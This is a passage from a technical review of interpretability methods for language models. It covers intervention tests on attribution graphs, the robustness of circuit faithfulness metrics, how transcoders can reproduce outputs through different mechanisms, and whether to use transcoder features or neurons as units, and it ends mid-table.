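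1. The software runs the original model on the prompt and records its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activities.
2. The analyst chooses the features, the factor $M$ and a range of layers, such as 1 to 5.
3. The software computes the changed MLP outputs for the whole range at once, from the recorded values.
4. It runs the model with the MLP outputs in layers 1 to 5 fixed at these values. From layer 6 on, the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual.
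5. The analyst compares later features and the output with those of the unchanged run.

Because the outputs inside the range are fixed, a feature at layer 3 can react to the change but can't pass its reaction on through layers 4 and 5, so the measured effect depends on where the range ends. In the "DAG" acronym example, the features for "Analytics" affect the output mainly through other features at layer 13 and above. If the range also covers those layers, suppressing the "Analytics" features should have less effect, because the intermediate features can no longer pass the change on.

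Iterative patching allows knock-on effects within the range. After changing a feature, the software recomputes the features at the next layer, continues this way to the end of the range, and then returns the result to the original model. But the replacement model computes these effects, and errors build up with each round of encoding and decoding. The researchers prefer constrained patching for testing a graph's edges.

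They also hold attention patterns at their recorded values, because the graph's edges leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. This keeps the test close to what the graph describes, but a successful test only shows what happens while attention patterns are fixed, whereas they can change in normal use.

With attention fixed, if the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the edge was calculated from the same decoder vectors and attention weights that carry the change. The result is certain when the range ends at B's own layer. The test is more informative about the effects that follow B. If B is supposed to excite C, and C to promote a word, the original model's MLP layers have to carry the change from B to C, and they may not do so.

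### Setting features to negative values

Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original values in their published tests, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Similar features outside the tested group, or the reconstruction errors, may carry some of the same information, and constrained patching leaves out whatever a feature writes after the chosen range of layers.

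Even a factor of −1 is sometimes too weak. In the "DAG" example, one group contained a single feature for saying a word with A as its second letter. Multiplying it by −1 barely affected the output, and the researchers saw an effect only at −5.

Multiplying a feature's usual activity by a factor such as −1 makes the effects of an intervention easier to see but harder to interpret. JumpReLU never returns a negative number, so no prompt gives a feature this activity. The effects may therefore come partly from the unusual value as well as from the loss of the feature.

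### Changing the answer to 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. In the graph, one path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed "lookup table" features for that pair of digits, which feed features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, for example from features for "about 30" and "about 59". The paths combine to give 95.

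The researchers reversed one group at a time:

| Group reversed | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| number ending in 6 | last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact | 98 |
| number ending in 9 | last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact | 91 |
| rough size of either number | size path suppressed, last-digit path intact | not given |
| lookup table for 6 and 9 | not given | spread over a range of about 5 |
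| sum ending in 95 | not given | spread over a wider band |

The results support the division into two paths. Both wrong answers are still in the nineties, as one would expect if the model had lost the last digit but kept the approximate size.

One possible explanation for the 98 fails when tested with a second intervention. With the 6 suppressed, the model may have added the remaining 9 to itself, which gives 18 and a last digit of 8. If so, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6, a last digit of 2 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The explanation would have looked convincing if the researchers had tried only the first intervention, and they warn readers not to take such "numerology" too seriously.

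The graph therefore correctly identifies which information travels together, but nobody has shown that it can predict the model's exact answer after an intervention. A reviewer can rely on this experiment to tell whether the last digit has its own path, but not to predict what the model will do when that path fails.

### Systematic tests

Case studies can be chosen because they worked, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured how much the original model's output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity alone.

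The researchers then compared the graph's influence between pairs of features with how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It would be 1 if the pairs with more influence always had larger effects. This is good evidence that strong connections in the graph tend to be strong in the original model. It is weaker evidence about any single edge, and no evidence about the absolute size of effects, because the rankings would match perfectly even if every effect were a tenth of what the graph implied. They also used absolute values, so the correlation doesn't test whether the graph correctly shows one feature raising or lowering another.

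Der and colleagues also tested signs, on graphs built from their three designs of sparse autoencoder. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, for 300 conversations and all three designs, with 36,000 interventions in total. The sign of the effect matched the sign of the edge almost 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The correlation between edge weights and effects varied more: it was weaker for turn-averaged features than for the other designs, and it fell as conversations grew longer. Even the design with the weakest correlations got the signs right, so predicting the direction of a strong edge's effect is evidently easy.

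A more demanding test is to check whether the local replacement model as a whole responds to an intervention as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both models, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

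These two figures are consistent. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling one to match the other as closely as possible still leaves a squared error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ times the other's squared length. Most of the error of 0.4 therefore comes from the direction of the response rather than its size, at least insofar as averages can be compared this way.

The discrepancies grow with depth. Errors in the direction of the response grow gradually, but errors in its size can become very large after several layers. The researchers suspect that this happens because the local replacement model has no working normalisation to limit sizes. Larger transcoders were slightly worse on direction and had larger errors in size, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. An analyst therefore can't assume that a transcoder with smaller error nodes will better predict the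 effects of an intervention.

This seems at odds with the many successful case studies. One reason may be that the case studies address easier questions. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a "very coarse level" and that predictions many layers downstream are much worse than predictions a few layers downstream.

### What weakens a passed test

An intervention test is weaker evidence for a graph when the analyst runs many versions of it and reports the most favorable result. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to find where a feature acts, but the largest of 15 measurements will tend to be large even if the graph is wrong. Choosing the result this way also makes the effect size useless as evidence of how much the mechanism matters.

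The interventions usually changed whole supernodes. If suppressing six features lowers the score of "basketball", one of the six may be responsible and the other five irrelevant, or one may work in the opposite direction. The interventions also mostly tested only whether the activity of later supernodes rose or fell, which many incorrect graphs would also predict correctly.

Suppression is a particularly weak test. When Birardi and Paulo tried to switch the model from one answer to another, random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did in three of the four subjects, but rarely produced the intended new answer. So an analyst who only suppressed a group of features and saw the correct answer weaken would have learned little about what the group represents.

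The result of an intervention also depends on its strength. The same study strengthened features by a factor of 20 by default and searched for a better factor when that failed. The successful factors clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Weaker changes often left the original answer in place, and stronger ones could disrupt the text. Searching for a factor can prevent a correct hypothesis from failing because of a poorly chosen strength, but it also makes an incorrect hypothesis more likely to pass.

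### A stronger test

An analyst can fix these problems mainly by writing down the features, the layer range, the factor and the expected size of the effect before running the intervention. The graph supplies the numbers for this prediction. Suppose the features for Michael Jordan contribute 2.5 to a basketball feature's pre-activation of 4.0. Removing them should leave 1.5, and reversing them should leave −1.0. If the basketball feature's threshold is 3.5, it will be off in both cases, and the local replacement model can compute how far the score of "basketball" should fall. If the original model's score falls by only a tenth of that, the graph has the direction of the effect right but has missed most of what supports the answer.

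It is also better to use values that the model produces naturally. In the addition example, an analyst could switch off the "ending in 6" features and switch on the "ending in 3" features at the strength they have in 33 + 59. If the last-digit path works as the graph suggests, the answer should change to 92. This prediction is much more specific than "the last digit will change", and the intervention doesn't require any feature to have a negative activity.

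The controls used by Birardi and Paulo should be standard, because they help separate the effect of a group's meaning from the effect of disturbing that many features at those layers. The effect of disturbance alone varies by task. Random features almost never produced the intended answer on state capitals, but they did so in 7.6% of attempts on company founders, where the labelled groups succeeded 41.7% of the time.

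Finally, the analyst should repeat the test with attention free to change, as Birardi and Paulo did throughout. If an effect disappears, the model may have compensated by attending elsewhere, in which case the mechanism matters less in normal use than the test with fixed attention suggested. Birardi and Paulo think free attention explains some of their failures. A success with free attention is more convincing because it can't be a result of holding attention fixed.

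### Disputes over circuit metrics

Researchers had similar arguments about an older kind of circuit, a set of attention heads and MLP layers, or of connections between them, that is supposed to perform a task across many prompts. To measure such a circuit's "faithfulness", researchers replace the activity of everything outside it and check how well the model still performs.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. That score changed substantially when Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead of whole components, used activity from another prompt instead of an average, or made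 replacements at every token position. With one reasonable method, the median score was well over 100%. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

Those extreme scores now look less alarming, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces them largely to division by small numbers. Their score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's. Suppose the full model shifts a probability by 0.01 and the circuit shifts it by 0.21. The ratio is 21, which looks very poor, but the gap is only 0.2. If the full model shifts the probability by 0.8 and the circuit shifts it by 0.4, the ratio is 0.5, which looks much better, but the gap is twice as large. This addresses the concern about outliers, but the score still depends on the method of replacement.

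The circuits are also unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts used to find a circuit and compared the resulting circuits. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections they share divided by all the connections in either, was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Changing the settings made an even larger difference. In one Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections with almost the same error rate, but the circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

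Fast approximations cause some of this instability, and Wu and colleagues reduced it with a better way of scoring connections. But when Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was still often about half its mean. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings.

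An attribution graph explains a single prompt, so resampling prompts can't change it. But the variation between prompts matters when using an effect measured on one prompt to predict its size on another.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to intervention tests in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, found by the same method. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. They argue that replacing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining parts unusual inputs, so a circuit can score well because it handles those inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong rankings reversed.

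Geng and colleagues' standard of comparison has its own weakness, because they also measured performance on new prompts with everything outside the circuit replaced, and the choice of replacement clearly matters. On a task about comparing years, using circuits they had made by editing a published one, the share of wrong rankings rose from 4.4% when the replacement was activity from other prompts to 53.4% when it was zeros.

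Changing a few transcoder features disturbs a model much less than replacing everything outside a circuit, but reversing their activations or multiplying them by 20 may still cause the same problem on a smaller scale. An analyst can check for this by repeating the intervention with the activations set to zero, to a negative value, and to values from a related prompt. If only the most extreme value has the expected effect, the result may reflect the disturbance more than the mechanism.

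## How a substitute can give the right outputs by the wrong steps

A transcoder with a perfect reconstruction score might still work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with zero reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function than the MLP layers compute, and so make large errors on other kinds of input. Even if the two agreed on every input, they might compute their outputs differently, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list through different steps.

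Olah thinks researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a layer's activity contains, and any set of readable features that adds up to that activity is a valid description. Analysts use a transcoder to describe how a layer computes its output, but a transcoder can have readable features and predict that output accurately on ordinary text even when the layer computes it differently.

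It is hard to check whether a substitute follows the original model's steps, because nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. The neurons are mostly interpretable, so they can serve as the true units. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same limit on how many can be active, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly.

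The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between the vector each neuron writes and the closest transcoder feature was 0.709, where exact recovery would give 1. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures (0.038 and 0.465), and Korznikov and colleagues see the result as favourable to transcoders. It also shows that a transcoder can have an error of 1% even though its features differ considerably from the true ones. Rarely active neurons may explain some of this, since they count as much as other neurons in the average similarity but contribute little to the error.

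### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's absolute-value layer, mentioned earlier, shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original lacks. For each number in a list, the layer computes

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

Each number in a training list is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists learns the true features almost exactly, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part.

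Olah then replaced some of the training examples with copies of one fixed list, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. When these copies made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional "datapoint feature", which contributes

$$\mathbf{p} \cdot \text{ReLU}(k\,\mathbf{p}^{T}\mathbf{x} - b)$$

to the output, where $k$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Suppose that $k = 1$ and $b = 2$. The feature's activity is then $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$ whenever that is positive. On $\mathbf{p}$ it equals 1, so the feature writes exactly the right output. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shift during training so that they stay off on $\mathbf{p}$.

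The true layer treats $\mathbf{p}$ like any other input. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the true layer lowers only the first output, while the datapoint feature lowers all three to 0.9.

The transcoder learns this feature because it makes the activity sparser. With it, $\mathbf{p}$ activates one feature instead of three. If each active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the sparsity loss, the datapoint feature lowers that loss by about $2\lambda$ every time $\mathbf{p}$ occurs. If $\mathbf{p}$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the average reduction per example is about $2\lambda r$. This rough calculation fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether datapoint features form.

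Language models probably memorise some passages, so a transcoder should have features for them. A feature that responds only to a famous quotation could therefore reflect memorisation by the model or only by the transcoder. An analyst can't tell which by looking at when the feature is active.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The datapoint feature gives the right output on $\mathbf{p}$ but the wrong derivatives. For the first three inputs and outputs, the two Jacobians are

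$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between them to the training loss:

$$\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2$$

Here the six wrong entries add up to a loss of 6, although the reconstruction error is zero. For any $k$ and $b$ that make the feature write the right output on $\mathbf{p}$, the loss is $3(1-k)^2 + 6k^2$, which is never less than 2.

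Calculating whole Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of compute. The software can instead multiply both Jacobians by the same random vector and compare the results, which gives the same loss on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah does not present Jacobian matching as a complete solution. Training can improve the derivatives without improving the mechanism, for example by producing features with large weights and strongly negative biases. These features are barely active, so a simple sparsity penalty has little effect on them, but they have large derivatives. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it is closer to a count of active features.

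A perfect match may not be desirable if the original model uses superposition. Suppose it spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. When the concept is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for unrelated things those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce the small, unrelated ones, which researchers want it to remove. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also compares Jacobians in the much larger Gemma 3 models.

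### Two steps that became one

In a network with more than one layer, a transcoder can also leave out an intermediate step. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so they knew exactly how it worked. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ.

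The network's first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which reads these results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

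It is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four were each active for one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both layers' outputs directly. The other four were active when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate results.

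A simpler formula, written by hand, shows how one step can replace two. The expression $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ is 1 for the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 for the other 15. Adding one such term for each true case gives

$$\begin{aligned} i = {} & \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

The one-step formula is correct for all 16 inputs and doesn't use $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. A graph based on it would have paths straight from the inputs to the answer and wouldn't show that the network first checks each pair. The network's answer depends on that check. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, $e$ and $g$ are both 1. If someone sets $e$ to 0 before the second layer uses it, the network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the formula still gives 1.

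Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, and they kept both steps. A first-layer feature in a per-layer transcoder can't write to the second layer's output, so the second layer needed its own feature, which read the first layer's output.

### Why sparsity penalties favour shortcuts

A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps because an active feature can write to more layers with almost no effect on sparsity. For example, a TopK transcoder allows a fixed number of active features, and each counts once toward that number whether it writes to one layer or thirty.

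The tanh penalty depends on the decoder vectors only through the length of the single vector formed by concatenating them. For vectors of equal length, this length grows with the square root of their number, so concatenating four gives a vector only twice as long as one of them.

Tanh reduces the extra penalty further. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the quantity inside the tanh is 2. The feature adds $\tanh(2) = 0.964$ to the loss, before multiplication by $\lambda$. If it writes equally strongly to four layers, the quantity doubles to 4 and the penalty rises to 0.999. Three more features, each writing to one of the additional layers, would instead add $3 \times 0.964 = 2.89$. Extending the shared feature to the three additional layers therefore increases the penalty by about an eightieth as much as adding three separate features.

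Lange and colleagues suggest measuring each decoder vector separately and adding up the lengths. The quantity inside the tanh would then grow in proportion to the number of layers. They had not tested this, but a researcher who had tried it on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. This may be because tanh levels off at 1. In the example, the quantity would rise from 2 to 8 instead of to 4, but the penalty on the feature would still be only 1.000.

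A shortcut still has to reproduce the outputs, which may require many features. The Boolean network has only 16 inputs, so a lookup table is small. A language model can receive far too many inputs for a complete table, so a transcoder may have to learn the intermediate steps to predict the outputs accurately. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The toy model therefore shows that the training objective can reward skipping a step, but not how often this happens in language models.

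### Indirect evidence from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3

If a feature can write to more layers with almost no added penalty, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on early features. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. In the cross-layer version, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer version, trained jointly under otherwise matched conditions, had a similar number in every layer.

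They also built graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2 2B, using transcoders that other teams had trained. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the top output. With the cross-layer transcoder, almost all the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true steps in either model. A cross-layer feature's whole contribution is assigned to the layer where it reads its input, even if most of its effect comes from what it writes to much later layers. The graphs would therefore give more weight to early layers even if the transcoder had only merged repeated versions of the same feature, without skipping any steps.

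Newer results also suggest that the pattern varies between models. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports how a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B divided 360 active features per token among 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than one would expect for a layer that is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. The paper explains both figures by how easily features can write to later layers. But layer 16, in the middle, received the most, at 14.4. A transcoder with JumpReLU, the activation function that Lange and colleagues used, also peaked there.

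### Two accounts of a memorised licence

Lange and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of transcoder suggest about a single prediction. The MIT licence, which accompanies much software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2 2B has memorised this passage and predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model uses general grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

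The cross-layer graph also has a feature for saying forms of "sell", but its inputs come mainly from features in layers 0 and 1, which identify individual tokens or are active on almost everything. The researchers could not find a counterpart to the verb-list group. If this graph is right, the model looks up a memorised passage and makes little use of general grammar.

If someone rewrites the licence, a model that combines grammar with memory should continue with a suitable verb even when it doesn't recognise the text, but a model that only looks up the passage might not.

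Further tests partly supported the per-layer account. The verb-list features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. When the researchers steered against these features, the model changed "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same intervention made it prefer words such as "publishing" and "printing". The features therefore correspond to something in the original model that can affect verb forms, in both memorised and new text.

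The tests don't show that the cross-layer transcoder missed the feature because it writes to many layers. The two transcoders came from different teams, so differences in training might also explain the missing feature. One reader objected that the case might show only that this transcoder lacked one feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions, and said they were working on more cases. They also accept that the cross-layer account could be correct and that the per-layer transcoder could have introduced an intermediate step that the original model doesn't use. In the abstract, they call the evidence from language models "preliminary".

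### How far the steps can diverge

Olah suggests that the problem has limits because a transcoder has to match the original model after every layer. If two sorting algorithms had to have the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues likewise hope that matching each layer's activity on varied training data keeps the mechanisms similar.

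The Boolean network shows that this argument has a gap when applied to cross-layer transcoders. The transcoder matched the outputs of both layers, but its training didn't require it to compute the second layer's output from the first's. The argument is stronger for per-layer transcoders, though the absolute-value example shows that a transcoder for a single layer can also produce the right outputs by the wrong steps.

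A cross-layer transcoder may also help the analyst by skipping steps. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. This simplifies the graph and makes tracing less likely to fail over one missing feature in a long chain.

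But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph couldn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say the cross-layer account is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the original model.

Lange and colleagues propose a test to distinguish repetition from an intermediate step. Blocking what one layer passes to the next should destroy the behaviour if the later layer transforms an earlier result into something new, as in the Boolean network, but not if the layers only add to the same feature. The distinction may be less clear in practice, because blocking the first Copenhagen feature would probably weaken the later ones even if all seven represent the same thing.

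It can also be unclear whether two accounts describe different mechanisms or the same one in different terms. In the review *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues discuss evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits, like those in the graph for 36 + 59. The review describes this as transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that the features behave like high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. If so, the graph may describe each sum roughly correctly without showing the general method behind all of them. Olah would call this a failure of simplicity rather than faithfulness, because it makes the model harder to understand without making the explanation wrong.

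### What faithfulness requires

One reader of the Boolean study argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on inputs unlike the training data, and suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. One author liked the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two networks could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so comparing their outputs would never reveal the difference.

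The hand-written formula for $i$ shows what is at stake:

| Test | Two-step network | One-step formula |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 original inputs | correct | correct |
| Any inputs between −1 and 1 | – | same output as the network |
| $a = b = 1$, $c = 1.5$, $d = -1.5$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ with $e$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the inputs always lie between −1 and 1, the formula always predicts the network's output correctly. By the reader's standard, it would adequately explain the output for those inputs, but it would still mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when $e$ fails. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by responses to perturbations, and the formula is unfaithful by that standard.

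Some researchers want a stricter standard, under which removing any part of the substitute must correspond to some change in the original model's weights. Olah's datapoint feature would fail this standard because removing it would spoil the transcoder's output on $\mathbf{p}$ and a few similar lists, and the true layer has no separate weights for those lists. Transcoders in general may be unable to meet this standard.

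How closely a substitute's steps should match the original model's depends on what the graph is for. A reviewer who only needs to predict the model's answers can use a substitute that takes different steps, as long as its predictions are right on the inputs that matter. But to disable a mechanism or monitor an intermediate result for signs of trouble, the reviewer needs to know that the original model has that mechanism or result.

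Even forecasting a model's outputs is hard without evidence about its steps, because nobody can test every input. The post *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR. Several different parts of the network, each run alone, gave the right answer on all four basic inputs. Adding noise and trying much larger inputs did not show that any one part best matched the full network. In a version trained with almost no noise, one part was more robust to noise while another did better on unfamiliar inputs. Tests on new inputs can rule out a wrong explanation, but several explanations may pass every test and still lead to different predictions for untested inputs.

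## Choosing the units: cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons

A graph's units partly determine how easily it can show the wrong steps. The units can be the features of a cross-layer transcoder, the features of per-layer transcoders, or the original model's own neurons. Neurons looked like the worst choice in 2025, but several studies from 2026 have made that less clear.

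| Units | Contents of the MLP error nodes | Main difficulty in drawing conclusions about the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer features | whatever features from this layer and all earlier ones fail to predict | one feature can merge or skip steps |
| Per-layer features | whatever this layer's features fail to predict | long paths meet more errors |
| All neurons | nothing | the graph is too large to read |
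| Strongest neurons only | the contributions of the other neurons | many weak neurons may matter together |

### Shorter paths or more local errors

In the 18-layer model's graphs for the capital-city analogy, the average path from token to output had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If errors supplied 20% of the input at each step, a trace along 2.3 edges would avoid errors about 60% of the time ($0.8^{2.3}$), and a trace along 3.7 edges about 44% of the time.

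Because its paths are shorter, a cross-layer graph may hide steps that the model repeats or needs. On this prompt, it couldn't show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and in the Boolean network, the cross-layer transcoder dropped a step that the answer depended on.

Errors are also easier to investigate in a per-layer graph. A per-layer transcoder reads the same input as the MLP layer it imitates, so an analyst can compare the two functions directly, including their derivatives. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the layer 10 MLP's output partly from features that read the residual stream at layer 1 or 2 instead of at that MLP's own input. Those features can't be compared with any single layer, and a small error at layer 10 shows only that the sum of all the contributions is close to the MLP's output.

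*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, October 2026) reports a hint that cross-layer connections match the original model poorly. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. But a feature that merges seven repeated Copenhagen features might also resemble no single neuron, so the correlation doesn't distinguish a harmless merger from a skipped step. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

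Before claiming that the model computes an intermediate result, an analyst should therefore look for it in a per-layer graph too, even if the cross-layer graph has better scores.

### What a graph of neurons gains and loses

An MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons write. If neuron $i$ has activity $a_i$ and writes along the vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, then

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

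An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so a graph that includes every neuron needs no MLP error nodes and has a replacement score of 1. But the graph is very large. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, so each token position would add about 348,000 nodes, compared with about 1,600 for a transcoder with 47 active features per layer.

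Edges into neurons are harder to define than edges into transcoder features. A feature's pre-activation is a linear function of the residual stream, so its inputs simply add up. Most current open models have gated neurons, which take two readings of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, and multiply them:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function, and $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive. If $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the activity is about 6. Assigning credit by derivatives gives each reading about 6, for a total of 12. Halving both credits restores the total, but the equal split is a convention for dividing a product between its factors. Using neurons as the units therefore removes the uncertainty from error nodes but adds some uncertainty about the edges.

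Keeping only the strongest neurons makes the graph smaller but brings an error back:

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \sum_{i\ \text{left out}} a_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

An error term made up of the model's own neurons has known parts, unlike a transcoder's error. The analyst can list those neurons, add any of them to the graph, and recompute the whole error for another prompt. The error may still consist of thousands of small contributions that nobody can interpret together.

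### Why neurons did better in 2026 than in 2025

When Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with thresholded neurons in 2025, the neurons did worse on every metric. Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got a similar result on Gemma 3 4B. They split each neuron into two units, one for positive and one for negative activity, because the two signs respond to different directions in the input. They then kept only the strongest units in each layer. This left more than 100% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The model's predictions also changed a great deal.

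The researchers added a trained correction, a linear map applied to the sum of the remaining contributions. This made the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's than those of transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, and it did the same in other models. Reconstruction was still worse than with transcoders. Adding a learned shortcut from the layer's input to its output improved reconstruction but not the predictions.

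Some of what transcoders learn therefore lowers reconstruction error without helping reproduce the model's behaviour, so an analyst can't choose between two kinds of unit by comparing the size of their errors.

The comparison favors the neurons, though, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons then did better. Giving the transcoders the same extra training would be fairer. The correction also turns the neurons into a substitute again. Each unit still responds to its input as the original neuron does, but it writes along $W\mathbf{w}_i$, where $W$ is the learned map, instead of along $\mathbf{w}_i$.

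Better tracing methods have also improved results with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and introduced a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through the neurons. The comparison was with autoencoders, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2025 finding about transcoders. The newer studies also use different models, which may explain part of the change.

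### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They examined 13 open-source transcoders, and the figures below are for five of them, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

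| Original model | Neuron features as a share of all features | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
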